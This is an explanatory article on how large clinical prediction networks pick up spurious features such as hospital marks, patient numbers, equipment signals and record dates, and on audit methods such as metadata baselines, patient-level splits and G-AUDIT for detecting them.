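# Interpreting large neural networks in clinical prediction and detecting spurious features

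## What clinical prediction networks learn and why they are hard to explain

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a diagnosis or a future health event for one patient. Its input may be a scan, a heart tracing, a table of laboratory results or staff notes. Many older models are short formulas that a doctor can work out on paper. A neural network is a much longer calculation, made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers (the weights), adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the total and passes the result on. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes.

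A network can usually learn to predict an outcome in more than one way. It can find pneumonia on a chest X-ray from the cloudy patch in the lung. It can also use a mark in the corner that differs between hospitals, if one of the hospitals treats far more pneumonia than the others. The mark is a spurious feature, an input signal that predicts the outcome in the collected data, but not for the reason people want the model to rely on, or not under the conditions in which they will use it. Interpretability research tries to establish what a network's predictions depend on. In medicine, much of its practical value is in catching spurious features before a model is used on patients.

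### From a patient record to a risk score

Hospitals want to know which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of networks that can estimate this. The networks, first named Comet and now Curiosity, come from Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States.

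A network can estimate the risk that a patient treated for heart failure will be readmitted by simulating what happens after discharge. Software turns each event in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis, drug order, blood result or visit, into tokens (codes from a fixed vocabulary) and puts them in time order. Other tokens represent the time between events. The network takes the sequence up to discharge and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. It repeats these steps until it has one simulated future, then starts again from discharge to simulate another. If 12 of 60 simulated futures contain a new admission within 30 days, the risk score is 12/60, or 0.20.

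During training, the network assigns probabilities to the next event in a real patient history, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual event more probable. Waxler and colleagues trained models this way on the records of 118 million patients, and their largest model has a billion weights. Nothing in the procedure refers to physiology. A potassium level and the fact that somebody ordered a potassium test at four in the morning are both tokens, and the network learns to use either one if it helps predict the next event. Most image networks have a simpler set-up, taking in one scan and producing one probability, but training adjusts their weights on the same principle.

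Developers test whether a model has learned anything beyond its training patients by holding some patients out and comparing their scores with what happened to them. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. Waxler and colleagues tested readmission prediction on 10,000 hospital discharges and obtained an AUROC of 0.770 with the largest Comet model, against 0.717 for the best model they had built for that task alone. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a programming error halved every score.

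Held-out patients also tend to come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a good result may not hold at other hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 outside studies of older Epic prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65, the readmission model 0.70 and the deterioration index 0.79, all below Epic's own figures. Epic responded that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has since passed an independent validation at four health systems. Such a drop can have many causes, including spurious features, different patients and different record-keeping habits.

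### The networks of 2026

Curiosity is a record model, which means it works on coded events. It is also the one closest to routine use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), twenty healthcare organisations are validating it, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

Image models take a scan or photograph as input. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, a recent study, examines a network that distinguishes patients with Alzheimer's disease from others using brain MRI. Software had first removed the skull from each image, a routine step, and the study found that this led the network to use features that the removal had introduced.

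Clinical language models take clinical notes as input. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes one, still a research system, that estimates the probability of future events from what staff had documented up to a given moment. The later record shows whether those events occurred.

General-purpose models, such as those behind public chatbots, can also predict outcomes from a patient's history without further medical training. *ReMedi* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, in this way. When the model was told to reason first instead of answering directly, its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 68.0% for death but fell from 62.8% to 50.3% for readmission. Newer models do very well on medical questions. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 96% on one English-language test set in *HealMed* (2026). Neither result settles how well a current general-purpose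 model would predict. The first comes from an old model, and the second comes from questions whose text determines the answer, whereas a patient's history does not determine what happens over the next month.

Some "AI" scores used on hospital wards are not large networks. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, reports on Epic's deterioration index, which recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. It alerts a rapid response team when the risk reaches the highest level. The announcement does not identify the type of model. An auditor should ask, because the difficulties described below grow with the size of the network.

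### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on how the prediction will be used. Suppose a network predicts sepsis, and one of its strongest inputs is an order for intravenous antibiotics. For a manager who needs to know how many intensive care beds sepsis patients will fill tomorrow, the order is good evidence, because it means a doctor suspects a serious infection, and doctors are often right. But the order is useless for an alarm that should catch sepsis before anyone suspects it, because doctors order the antibiotics only after they suspect an infection. The network's weights and AUROC can be identical in both cases.

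Scans have the same problem. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Popular X-ray collections contain many images taken after treatment, in which a chest drain is visible, so a network can score well by detecting drains. This shortcut might be adequate for counting past cases in an archive, but it would not help identify untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis and don't yet have a drain.

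Developers sometimes cannot tell whether a network detected a disease early or relied on signs that a doctor already suspected it. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases. For most of the diseases, the largest model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before the diagnosis, but their analysis does not address whether the flags came from a diagnostic workup already under way. If a doctor suspected liver disease and had already ordered tests, the network may have flagged the patient because of those tests. The result would still help with planning, but it would be much weaker evidence of early detection.

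Audits often confuse whether an attribute is recoverable with whether the clinical model relies on it. An attribute is recoverable if some model can predict it from the input. Reliance is a stronger claim, that the clinical model's output changes when only that attribute changes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that scans carry traces of sex, age, race, hospital and scanner, some of them invisible to people, and concludes that these traces are available as potential shortcuts. A given network may not use them, since networks ignore much of the information in a chest X-ray.

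*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts the best-known case in the field, a pneumonia classifier that could identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Knowing the hospital and its pneumonia rate was enough to make a reasonable prediction. This ability shows only that the classifier could identify the hospital, not that it used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The classifier also did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, which suggests that it did rely on this information, but the evidence is indirect because new hospitals differ in other ways too.

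### Why a regression is readable and a network is not

Logistic regression, the standard formula in medical statistics, looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. If x1 records a previous admission and b1 is 0.7, a previous admission multiplies the odds by e^0.7, about 2, whatever the other inputs are. So anyone can check whether the formula relies on a hospital code by looking up that code's weight.

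In a large network, no single weight shows how an input affects the prediction. Even the smallest Comet model has 62 million weights, which would make reading them slow. The greater difficulty is that each weight past the first layer connects one intermediate result to another, so it doesn't correspond to a particular input.

Interactions between inputs also make networks hard to explain. For example, a single unit might compute x1 + x2 − 1 and replace negative totals with zero, where x1 is 1 if the patient takes a drug that raises potassium and x2 is 1 if the patient has kidney disease. Adding the drug leaves the unit's output at 0 in a patient with healthy kidneys but raises it from 0 to 1 in a patient with kidney disease, so the drug has no single effect on the output. A regression can include interactions too, but a statistician adds each one as a named term in the formula, whereas a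 network can form a great many that nobody has listed.

The intermediate results also do not correspond to medical concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the internals of networks, describes how networks encode features in overlapping combinations of units, so each unit contributes to many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network can store more features than it has units if few of those features occur together.

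A small case shows how. Suppose two units have to store three features of a chest X-ray: fluid around the lung, a pacemaker and a hospital's corner mark. Give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- fluid: (1, 0)
- pacemaker: (−0.5, 0.87)
- corner mark: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two unit values by the matching components of that feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. If only fluid is present, the units hold (1, 0). The reading for fluid is 1, and the other two come out at −0.5 and become 0, so all three readings are correct. If fluid and the corner mark are both present, the units hold (0.5, −0.87) and each of the two features reads 0.5 instead of 1. Storing three features in two units therefore causes interference, but only when features occur together. It also makes single units ambiguous, since a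 value of −0.5 in the first unit may mean a pacemaker or a corner mark, and the second unit is needed to tell which.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that in large networks, the total number of features must far exceed the number of units, while far fewer features than units are active at any moment. *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies rare features as the natural candidates for sharing units. This is a problem for auditors because an unusual device or one small clinic's label is a rare feature. These results are general, and how far they apply to any particular clinical network is an open question. One response to superposition is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder,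 to separate the shared features.

The last obstacle is redundancy in the data. Kidney failure can show up in the creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), a repeat test, a call to a kidney specialist and a reduced drug dose. If an auditor deletes one of these inputs and the prediction does not change, the network may have ignored that input, or the others may have supplied the same information. Redundancy also causes problems for regression, and it can occur with only two inputs.

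### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Let x1 be 1 if a scan shows the sign of a disease, and let x2 be 1 if the scan has a hospital's mark. Each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the sign appears in every patient with the disease and in no one else. In the collected data, x1 and x2 are always equal, because every patient with the disease went to the hospital that marks its scans and everyone else went elsewhere. The model's score is w1·x1 + w2·x2.

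Since x1 = x2, the score equals (w1 + w2)·x1. Every model with w1 + w2 = 1 therefore gives a score of 1 to each patient with the disease and 0 to each patient without it, whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. Any two of these models give the same score to any given patient, in training and in any held-out sample from the same hospitals, so measuring accuracy on those patients cannot distinguish the models. More patients of the same kind would not help.

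They differ when the sign or the mark appears without the other. Each cell in the table gives the score for a patient with the disease, then the score for a patient without it, then the AUROC.

| Where the model runs | Sign only (1, 0) | Mark only (0, 1) | Half each (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals | 1, 0; AUROC 1 | 1, 0; AUROC 1 | 1, 0; AUROC 1 |
| Hospital that marks no scans | 1, 0; AUROC 1 | 0, 0; AUROC 0.5 | 0.5, 0; AUROC 1 |
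| Hospital that marks only healthy patients | 1, 0; AUROC 1 | 0, 1; AUROC 0 | 0.5, 0.5; AUROC 0.5 |

At the hospital without marks, the mixed model still has a perfect AUROC, even though it relies on the mark for half its score and now predicts only half the risk it should for sick patients. So even a test at a new hospital can miss this kind of reliance if researchers report only AUROC.

In this example, the random starting weights determine the final weights. Because x1 and x2 are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, while weights that start at 0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.4 and 0.6. At the hospital that marks only healthy patients, the first pair of weights ranks every patient correctly and the second ranks every patient wrongly.

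D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The networks differed only in their random starting point and in which of three standard types of unit they used, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test data. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. Even two networks that differed only in their random starting point were affected very differently, and most of the decisions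 that flipped in one network were for different patients and moments from those that flipped in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues point out that time of day is partly physiological information, because kidney function varies over the day. Their networks relied on the timestamp, but in a preliminary test, a network trained without it was just as accurate on the ordinary test data.

Other spurious features are harder to remove without losing accuracy. The same researchers discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. Removing the ink would lower the test score but could still improve the model for a patient whom no doctor has examined.

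In practice, more than chance determines which of several equally accurate models training produces. Geirhos and colleagues gave the field its general account of this in 2020, under the name shortcut learning. They sort decision rules by the data on which they work. Some work only on the training data. Others also pass the ordinary test, which uses new data of the same kind. Of these, only the few intended rules still work when conditions change, and the rest are shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so shape, position and even the number of white pixels all give the right answer. The network learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

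The network learned position because position was easier for that kind of network to learn. Once a simple predictor works, the usual training objective provides little pressure to find another, and the usual training method also tends to find simple functions. The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut. A hospital's metal token, which has the same shape and position every time, is presumably easier to learn than the many appearances of pneumonia.

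The same problem has several other names, including the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to its handler's posture and expression (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

Shortcut learning is now a familiar idea, but most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for it nor report on it. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reported this in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, which reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. The detection methods they found work on the model, on the data, or on measures of uncertainty and bias. The remedies alter the data, separate or suppress features inside the network, or bring in medical knowledge. If a study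 hasn't tested for shortcuts, a high AUROC doesn't show which row of the table the next hospital will be in.

### Three things called an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction may want different things. Suppose a network predicts at three in the morning that a patient is at high risk of kidney injury.

Someone who asks for an explanation of a prediction may want to know which inputs mattered. An attribution assigns each input a number by a stated rule, and might give a large share to the hour of the last creatinine test. Others want to know what the network computes inside, including which units respond to a night-time test and how later layers combine that response with a rising creatinine level. A doctor at the bedside usually wants a reason to believe that this patient's kidneys are in danger, such as low blood pressure or a toxic drug. The hour of a blood test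 does not harm the kidneys, although it may be a sign that a colleague was worried enough to order the test.

An answer that satisfies one of these requests can fail another. An attribution may correctly show that the hour affected the score but tell the doctor nothing about the kidneys. The reverse is more dangerous, because a general-purpose model can write a medically sound paragraph about low blood pressure to accompany a score that depended on the hour, and a reader who finds the paragraph convincing has no reason to look further.

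Waxler and colleagues describe Comet's simulated futures as a unique form of interpretability, because clinicians can study the sequence of events that the model predicts may lead to an outcome. If a simulated future includes a stroke in the fourth month, for example, a cardiologist can check whether that is plausible. But the simulated future is still an output of the network, and it does not identify which entries in the record made the stroke likely. A network that relied on one hospital's coding habits could produce a future that looks just as believable.

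## Checking the data for identifiers, hospital marks and equipment signals

An audit can start before the network is trained. Training rewards a network for using a spurious feature only if the feature predicts the outcome in the collected data and leaves some trace in the input. Both conditions depend only on the data, so an auditor can check them with simple statistics and a separate model trained just for the audit.

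The auditor first lists everything about how the data were collected that could differ between patients. For scans, the list includes the hospital, the department, the machine's manufacturer, whether the machine was portable, and the size and compression of the image file. For records, it includes the patient number, the insurer and which tests are missing. The list should also include who or what assigned the disease label, because hospitals label differently. Dates belong on the list too, but they need separate checks. The auditor then checks whether each attribute predicts the outcome and whether a model can recover that attribute from the input.

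### A patient number that predicted cancer

A field as unpromising as the patient number decided the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. Siemens Medical Solutions ran the contest that year, and the task was to detect breast cancer in X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had picked out 102,294 suspicious spots in the images, 623 of them cancerous, and described each spot with 117 numbers whose meaning the company did not explain.

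The winning team, from IBM and Tel Aviv University, plotted the patient numbers against the outcome. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report that the numbers fell into three separate ranges:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

The top range could be split further at 4,870,000. All 18 of its cancer patients had numbers below that boundary, along with only three healthy patients. None of the 1,023 patients above it had cancer. By these counts, ranking patients by the cancer rate of their range, without using the images, gives an AUROC of about 0.95. Part of that result comes from hindsight, because the team drew the last boundary after seeing who had cancer, but the pattern also held in the competition's test data.

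The team gave its models the range as an extra input with four possible values. The competition's first task was to rank the spots by likelihood of cancer. The score was the area under a curve showing the share of cancer patients found, measured between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, so a perfect score was 0.1. In the team's own tests, a linear model scored 0.0834 without the range, which meant it found about 83% of the cancer patients on average, and 0.0882 with it. After further refinements, the team won with 0.0933. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) reports that the runner-up scored 0.089.

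The number mattered far more in the second task, which was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible. One cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Without the number, the team's models typically placed a cancer patient among the first 200 or so patients. With it, the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

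Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the patient number would not be enough. If the number ranges reflected different sources of data, the images might also differ, for instance because the machines were calibrated differently. So they tried to predict a patient's range from the 117 image features alone. They used only benign spots, because cancer rates differed so much between ranges that a model could otherwise have guessed the range by recognising cancer. A logistic regression still identified the group numbered below 20,000 with an AUROC of 0.865 and the group above 4,870,000 with an AUROC of 0.75.

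Any reasonable model could therefore infer the group to some extent, and with it the group's cancer rate, even without the number. Perlich and colleagues concluded that all the reported results were probably inflated, including those of teams that had never looked at the number. Their test shows that the group could be inferred from the image features, but not how much this inflated the results. Benign tissue might also have differed between groups for medical reasons, such as age.

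The winners had guessed that the ranges came from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre and a treatment centre. The organisers later said the ranges arose because they had combined examples from different time periods to increase the number of cancer cases.

Whether the number was spurious depends on why it predicted cancer. Rosset and colleagues argue that if the ranges had corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, a model for those regions could legitimately have used them, although a direct record of the region would have been better. In the competition, a patient's range seems to have depended partly on whether she had cancer, and a new screening patient will have no such number. Rosset and colleagues also warn that anonymisation can create this problem, because when a hospital replaces real identifiers with numbers from a computer system, the new numbers may encode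 when and where the system issued them.

### Hospitals and machines in the pixels

Whole images give a network much more information than the KDD Cup features, which were summaries computed by Siemens. The pneumonia case that Geirhos and colleagues made famous comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

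The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a scan as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

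Zech and colleagues built a baseline that ignored the image and scored each patient by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital. Its AUROC was 0.861 on pooled test data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It did this well without any medical information because pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH, so the baseline ranked them correctly. In about 25%, both patients came from the same hospital and tied, which counts as half. Adding 0.73 to half of 0.25 gives about 0.86.

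A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the same pooled data, only 0.07 above the baseline of 0.861. When the researchers tested it within each hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot help to rank patients, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, and it scored 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled 0.931 is a more misleading figure than the 0.815, although people often describe the drop between them as a model failing at a new hospital. Networks trained on one hospital alone did no better in Indiana, with AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.756.

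A baseline like this takes almost no work, and an auditor can extend it to the whole list by training a small model on only the metadata (hospital, machine, file size and so on), with no medical content. The auditor should report this model's AUROC with the network's pooled AUROC and the network's AUROC within each hospital. A strong baseline does not prove that the network relies on the metadata, but it makes the pooled AUROC poor evidence that the network detects disease. Matching patients on such attributes, as a study of hip fractures did, tests whether the network relies on them.

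Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from an image. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but cropping it out would probably not have solved the problem. The researchers divided the network's last image layer into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image each indicated the NIH with at least 95% certainty. That count may exaggerate how widespread the clues were, because each region in a late layer also contains information from surrounding parts of the image. Even so, differences in image processing or compression could affect every part of an image.

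Using data from a single hospital does not remove such signals. Among Mount Sinai's portable scans, a network distinguished those from inpatient wards from those from the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered why the task was so easy only by looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

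None of this yet shows that a pneumonia network uses the hospital to make its predictions. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each group. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
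|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals, whichever hospital had more cases. None of that gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on differences between the hospitals, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. It is less certain that the networks became worse in Indiana, because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

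### Knees that "predict" beer drinking

Pneumonia is visible on chest X-rays, so a model that predicts it well may be detecting the disease itself. To rule out that kind of explanation, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose outcomes that a knee X-ray should not show. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

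*AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* (Shryock, 2024) describes a study that used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knees. Hill and colleagues traced the neural networks' predictions to several confounding variables, including differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. Correcting for these did not eliminate the effect. When the researchers removed one clue, such as the site or the manufacturer, the networks used others, and preprocessing the images could not simply remove the features involved. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

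Differences in sex and build may explain some of the beer result. A knee X-ray reveals something about both, and both are plausibly related to drinking beer.

Even so, an auditor can borrow the design by training the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images cannot show. If that network reaches an AUROC of 0.73, the same score for a new and surprising medical finding in those images is weak evidence that the finding is real. The comparison is less useful for a disease with well-known visible signs, where the question is how much of the score comes from those signs.

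### The same patient on both sides of the split

The patient's identity is another signal that has nothing to do with disease. Many datasets contain several scans or visits per person. The NIH collection, for example, has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of individual images to training and 20% to testing. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

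When a patient has X-rays in both the training and test sets, the network can do well on the test image without detecting the disease. During training it may learn to associate heart failure with one person's combination of an old rib fracture, a pacemaker and a curved spine. It then predicts heart failure when the same combination appears in that person's test X-ray. For a chronic disease the prediction will usually be right, but the learned association doesn't help with new patients. The same thing can happen with patient records, since an age, a district and a rare diagnosis can be enough to identify someone.

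Two knees from the same participant can cause the problem as easily as two visits. *Artificial intelligence in the biomechanics of knee osteoarthritis*, a review, describes an attempt to predict who would benefit from hyaluronic acid injections, using MRI and clinical data. Splitting the data by knee instead of by participant inflated the AUROC of the model that combined both data types. Exact or near copies of a sample are an extreme case. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, another review, discusses a model that predicted lung cancer mutations from tissue images. The first results looked very promising, but later analyses suggested that the model might have exploited confounding factors or samples duplicated across the training and test sets.

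The remedy is to put all of a patient's images and visits on the same side of the split. Zech and colleagues did this for the NIH and Mount Sinai data, with 70% of patients in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set. This requires a patient identifier, which the Indiana data lacked, so when the researchers needed to split those images, they could only group images of a patient taken on the same occasion. A patient number should therefore stay in the data file but be left out of the model's input.

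An auditor should confirm that no patient number appears in both the training and test sets, then search for near-identical images or records, because one person may have different numbers at two hospitals. If the developer split the data by image, retraining with a split by patient gives an estimate of how much the overlap inflated the score. Splitting by patient does not control for hospital or equipment signals, because data from new patients at the same hospital contain the same marks.

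### Scoring the whole list with G-AUDIT

An auditor with dozens of attributes to check needs a way to decide which to investigate first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. It gives every attribute two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute provides about the outcome, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input.

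Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the outcome Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. If a fraction p of patients has the disease, then H(Y) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). This is 0 bits when every patient has the same outcome and 1 bit when half have the disease. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. It is the average of the entropies within each group of patients who share a value of A, weighted by group size.

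In the KDD Cup data, 6.9% of patients had cancer, so the entropy of cancer status is about 0.36 bits. Within the four ranges of patient ID numbers, it averages about 0.17 bits. Knowing a patient's range therefore removes a little over half of the uncertainty about whether they had cancer.

G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the entropies involved and the number of categories. Without this adjustment, an attribute with a different value for every patient would appear to predict the outcome perfectly, because each group would contain one person. Patient numbers therefore have to be entered as ranges.

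To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. It divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, predicts the attribute in the part left out, and repeats this until every patient has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values of the attribute.

Disease can affect the input, as pneumonia affects an X-ray. If one hospital has most of the pneumonia cases, a model can predict the hospital by detecting pneumonia, and the hospital will seem to have left a mark on the image when it has not. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate attribute models for patients with each outcome. Perlich and colleagues used only benign spots for the same reason.

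When the input describes causes of the outcome, separating patients by outcome would do harm, so G-AUDIT does not do it. Suppose that wounds and infections are unrelated among intensive care patients but that both can kill. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had an infection. A model trained only on patients who died could then use signs of infection to predict who had wounds. The auditor has to decide whether the input describes causes of the outcome, and the data alone may not be enough to tell.

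Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on images, text and tables. The images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
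| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the dimensions of the original image file ranked highest. Height and width can indicate which camera or clinic produced the photograph. The original height was still recoverable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test. The table also shows why an audit needs both scores. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave no information about malignancy in this collection, while age gave some information but was hard to detect.

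For text, the researchers used 5,201 short passages from medical records, and the task was to decide whether words such as "claims" or "refused" stigmatised the patient. In two of the three versions of the task, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the third, which concerned doubts about the patient's credibility, all the utilities were low. A high rank for specialty doesn't rule out unequal performance between groups of patients, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

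The tabular data came from 34,386 intensive care records, and the task was to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing measurements. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the input as a negative number. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable, but that alone does not make them spurious, since a patient on a ventilator is more likely to die. Drenkow and colleagues say that someone with medical knowledge must judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a reasonable input.

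The utilities for skin lesions look tiny, and values from different datasets are not directly comparable. To show what such utilities could mean in practice, the researchers planted an artificial mark that any network can detect. They varied how closely the mark followed the outcome in training, then tested the networks on images where the relationship was reversed. When the mark's utility was similar to that of year or image height, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the planted mark and their relationship to the disease seldom reverses completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images only, also used planted marks and reliably identified nearly imperceptible ones across hundreds of trained models.

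G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically have revealed known shortcuts such as watermarks and the chest drains in pneumothorax images, but it could do so only if the dataset recorded which images contain them. Sometimes a recorded attribute is a proxy for an unrecorded one, as image height may be for the camera and the patient number was for the time period. The method also scores attributes one at a time, so it could miss two that predict the outcome only in combination.

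People have to look for everything else themselves. Rosset and colleagues recommend examining the data with few preconceptions, and the KDD Cup team made its discovery by plotting a column that few modellers would think to use. An implausibly good attribute model is another reason to look at the images. At Mount Sinai, viewing a few dozen scans from each department side by side would have revealed the reversed black and white.

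## Checking whether record dates predict the outcome

The date of a record can predict the outcome even when the disease has not changed over the years and the network is not given a date. The network can infer roughly when a scan or record was made, as it did with the knee X-rays. Every study also stops collecting outcomes at some point, so its most recent patients have had less time to fall ill or be confirmed as healthy. Balancing the hospitals or machines in the data does not remove this link between date and outcome, because it comes from how the study defines its outcomes.

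### How a record reveals its date

When hospitals replace scanners, adopt new tests or rewrite note templates, each change leaves traces in later records. A new record system leaves some of the clearest traces. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital changed its record software in 2008, and the new software used a different code for every measurement. The code for heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a value under item 211 shows that the record predates the switch.

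The public version of MIMIC-III hides the real dates by moving each patient's stay to a random time between 2100 and 2200, but it keeps the item codes. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years, trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. With the raw codes, the AUROC of one model for death in intensive care fell by as much as 0.29 after the hospital switched record systems. When the researchers grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that the old and new codes for heart rate fed the same input, the drop shrank to 0.06.

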